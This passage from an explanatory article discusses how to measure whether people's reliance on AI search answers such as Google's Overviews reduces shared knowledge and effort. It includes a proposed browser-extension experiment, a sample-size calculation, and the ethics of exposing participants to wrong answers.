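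### How much does effort fall as AI improves?

All these figures describe people's habits at one moment. Kallel and El Louadi want to know how the habits change when AI gets better, because that response largely determines whether shared knowledge could collapse. They define the elasticity of effort as:

ε = −(∂e/∂a) × (a/e)

Here *e* is effort and *a* is now the accuracy of AI advice, so ε is roughly the percentage fall in effort divided by the percentage rise in accuracy. Oumi's audit, for example, found that the accuracy of Overviews rose from 85% to 91%, an increase of about 7%. If people had written 3.5% fewer gardening posts as a result, ε would be 0.5, and if they had written 14% fewer, it would be 2.

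AI tools reach different teams, companies or countries at different times. Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating dependence by comparing changes in public contributions, such as forum answers, shared code and written explanations, between those that have a tool and those that don't. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan made a similar comparison for Wikipedia views.

Researchers could use the uneven spread of Overviews as a natural test. Aral and colleagues found them in seven countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025, but not in France. Researchers could compare, for instance, how many people edit French-language articles of mainly French interest with how many edit similar articles of mainly Belgian interest. This would estimate how people respond to having Overviews, not ε itself, because the arrival of Overviews isn't the same as an improvement in their accuracy.

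Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge a similar limit in their proposal. It measures visible contributions, whereas the model's ε covers all the effort people make. If gardeners move their discussions to a private chat group, their effort will seem to have fallen even if it hasn't. They suggest tracking several public sites at once, or getting private data through agreements with companies.

Kallel and El Louadi also want researchers to separate people who contribute less from people who stop. Suppose 100 gardeners each write ten posts a year on a forum. If each writes one post fewer, the total falls from 1,000 to 900. It falls by the same amount if ten gardeners leave and the rest don't change, but then the forum also loses everything those ten people knew. Kallel and El Louadi think departures matter more for collapse. They also warn that the response in the first few months may differ a lot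 from the response after years, once professional rules and habits have adapted.

Researchers could measure how people respond to an AI's accuracy more directly by randomly giving them better or worse AI, as Dell'Acqua did with recruiters. This is easier to justify when people are reviewing practice CVs than when they will act on the AI's answers.

### A study that researchers could run

A browser panel could measure whether the same people check AI answers, notice mistakes and hold false beliefs. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) shows that researchers can sometimes run experiments on AI search answers without Google's help. The Washington Post randomly assigned readers searching its site to two groups: 10,922 saw AI answers above the ordinary results, and 26,639 saw only the ordinary results. But they were searching one newspaper's articles, so a test of how people check facts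 would need to cover the wider web.

Researchers could instead use a browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's to hide Overviews from half the participants for two weeks, while the other half saw them as usual. During that time, everyone would look up the same kinds of factual question however they normally would, then give an answer or say they didn't know.

Each person would get five questions that Overviews usually answer wrongly and five that they usually answer correctly. Auditors would find these questions beforehand and build a pool of at least 60, so that a few odd ones don't decide the result. Waiting for mistakes to turn up in ordinary browsing would be much less efficient. Someone who makes 98 searches in two weeks, as Agarwal and Sen's participants did on average, would see about 41 Overviews. Even if 9% were wrong, each person would see fewer than four mistakes, and the researchers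 would have to fact-check all 41 Overviews to find them.

The study would mainly compare how often people in the two groups give wrong answers to the questions that Overviews get wrong. The extension would also record which pages people opened and what each Overview contained. Four weeks later, everyone would answer the same questions again without searching, which would show whether the false beliefs had lasted. They would then look up some new questions with Overviews hidden, to test whether the people who had been using Overviews had become worse at searching. A month may be too short to detect a loss of skill, so finding none would be weak evidence that Overviews don't cause one.

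For a single question per person, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who answer wrongly without and with the Overview. With the constant set at 7.84, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If 30% answer wrongly without the Overview and 40% with it, each group needs about 350 people.

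But some participants would get a correct Overview or none. If only 60% of the group saw the mistake, the difference would shrink from 10 points to 6, and each group would need about 960 people. Asking each person five such questions would reduce that number. If one person's answers have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, five of them provide as much information as about 2.8 answers from separate people, so 345 people per group would be enough. Allowing for a quarter to drop out before the follow-up raises this to 460 per group, or 920 in total, which is fewer than the 1,065 in Agarwal and Sen's study.

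A panel of that size couldn't measure how often people report mistakes, and only the companies have enough data to do so. The 460 people with Overviews would see about 1,400 wrong answers between them. If they noticed 20% of those and reported 1% of the ones they noticed, the researchers would have about three reports to analyse.

### What would be ethical?

Researchers who find a false answer would have a reason not to report it, because the experiment would end if Google fixed it. Meanwhile, other people would keep reading the mistake. Researchers should therefore use only harmless errors, such as the wrong year for a museum's opening, and report them as soon as the two weeks end. They should immediately report any wrong answer about medicine, herbicide doses, voting or a named person's conduct, and leave it out of the study.

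If researchers used the extension to insert false answers, every participant would see the same mistake, but the researchers would be misleading people under Google's name. Replaying a saved copy of a real Overview that contained a mistake would be less deceptive, but it would still mislead participants, especially if Google had since corrected it. In both cases, participants could repeat the mistake to people who never agreed to take part.

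Participants should agree beforehand to see some wrong information and get the right answers, with sources, after the follow-up. The warning would probably make them more careful than usual, so the study might underestimate how often people accept mistakes. Participants would wait a month for corrections, which is another reason to use only facts that nobody will act on.

### Dependence without harm

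If people with Overviews got more of these questions wrong, it would show that they depend on Overviews, but not that Overviews leave them worse informed overall. The other five questions, which Overviews usually answer correctly, are there to test the overall effect.

Suppose seeing a wrong Overview raises the share of people who answer wrongly from 30% to 40%, while seeing a right one lowers it from 20% to 12%. If 9% of Overviews are wrong, the wrong ones add 0.9 wrong answers per hundred questions (9% of 10 points) and the right ones prevent about 7.3 (91% of 8 points). People would depend on the Overviews and hold fewer false beliefs because of them. With these invented numbers, Overviews would cause more wrong answers than they prevent only if more than about 44% of them were wrong.

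This calculation counts only what each person believes. It leaves out the mistakes that people no longer report for others' benefit, and it treats every mistake as equally serious, even though one wrong medicine dose can do more damage than seven wrong museum dates. It also assumes that people would keep the same habits if the error rate changed, so researchers would need to audit the answers and test the readers repeatedly.
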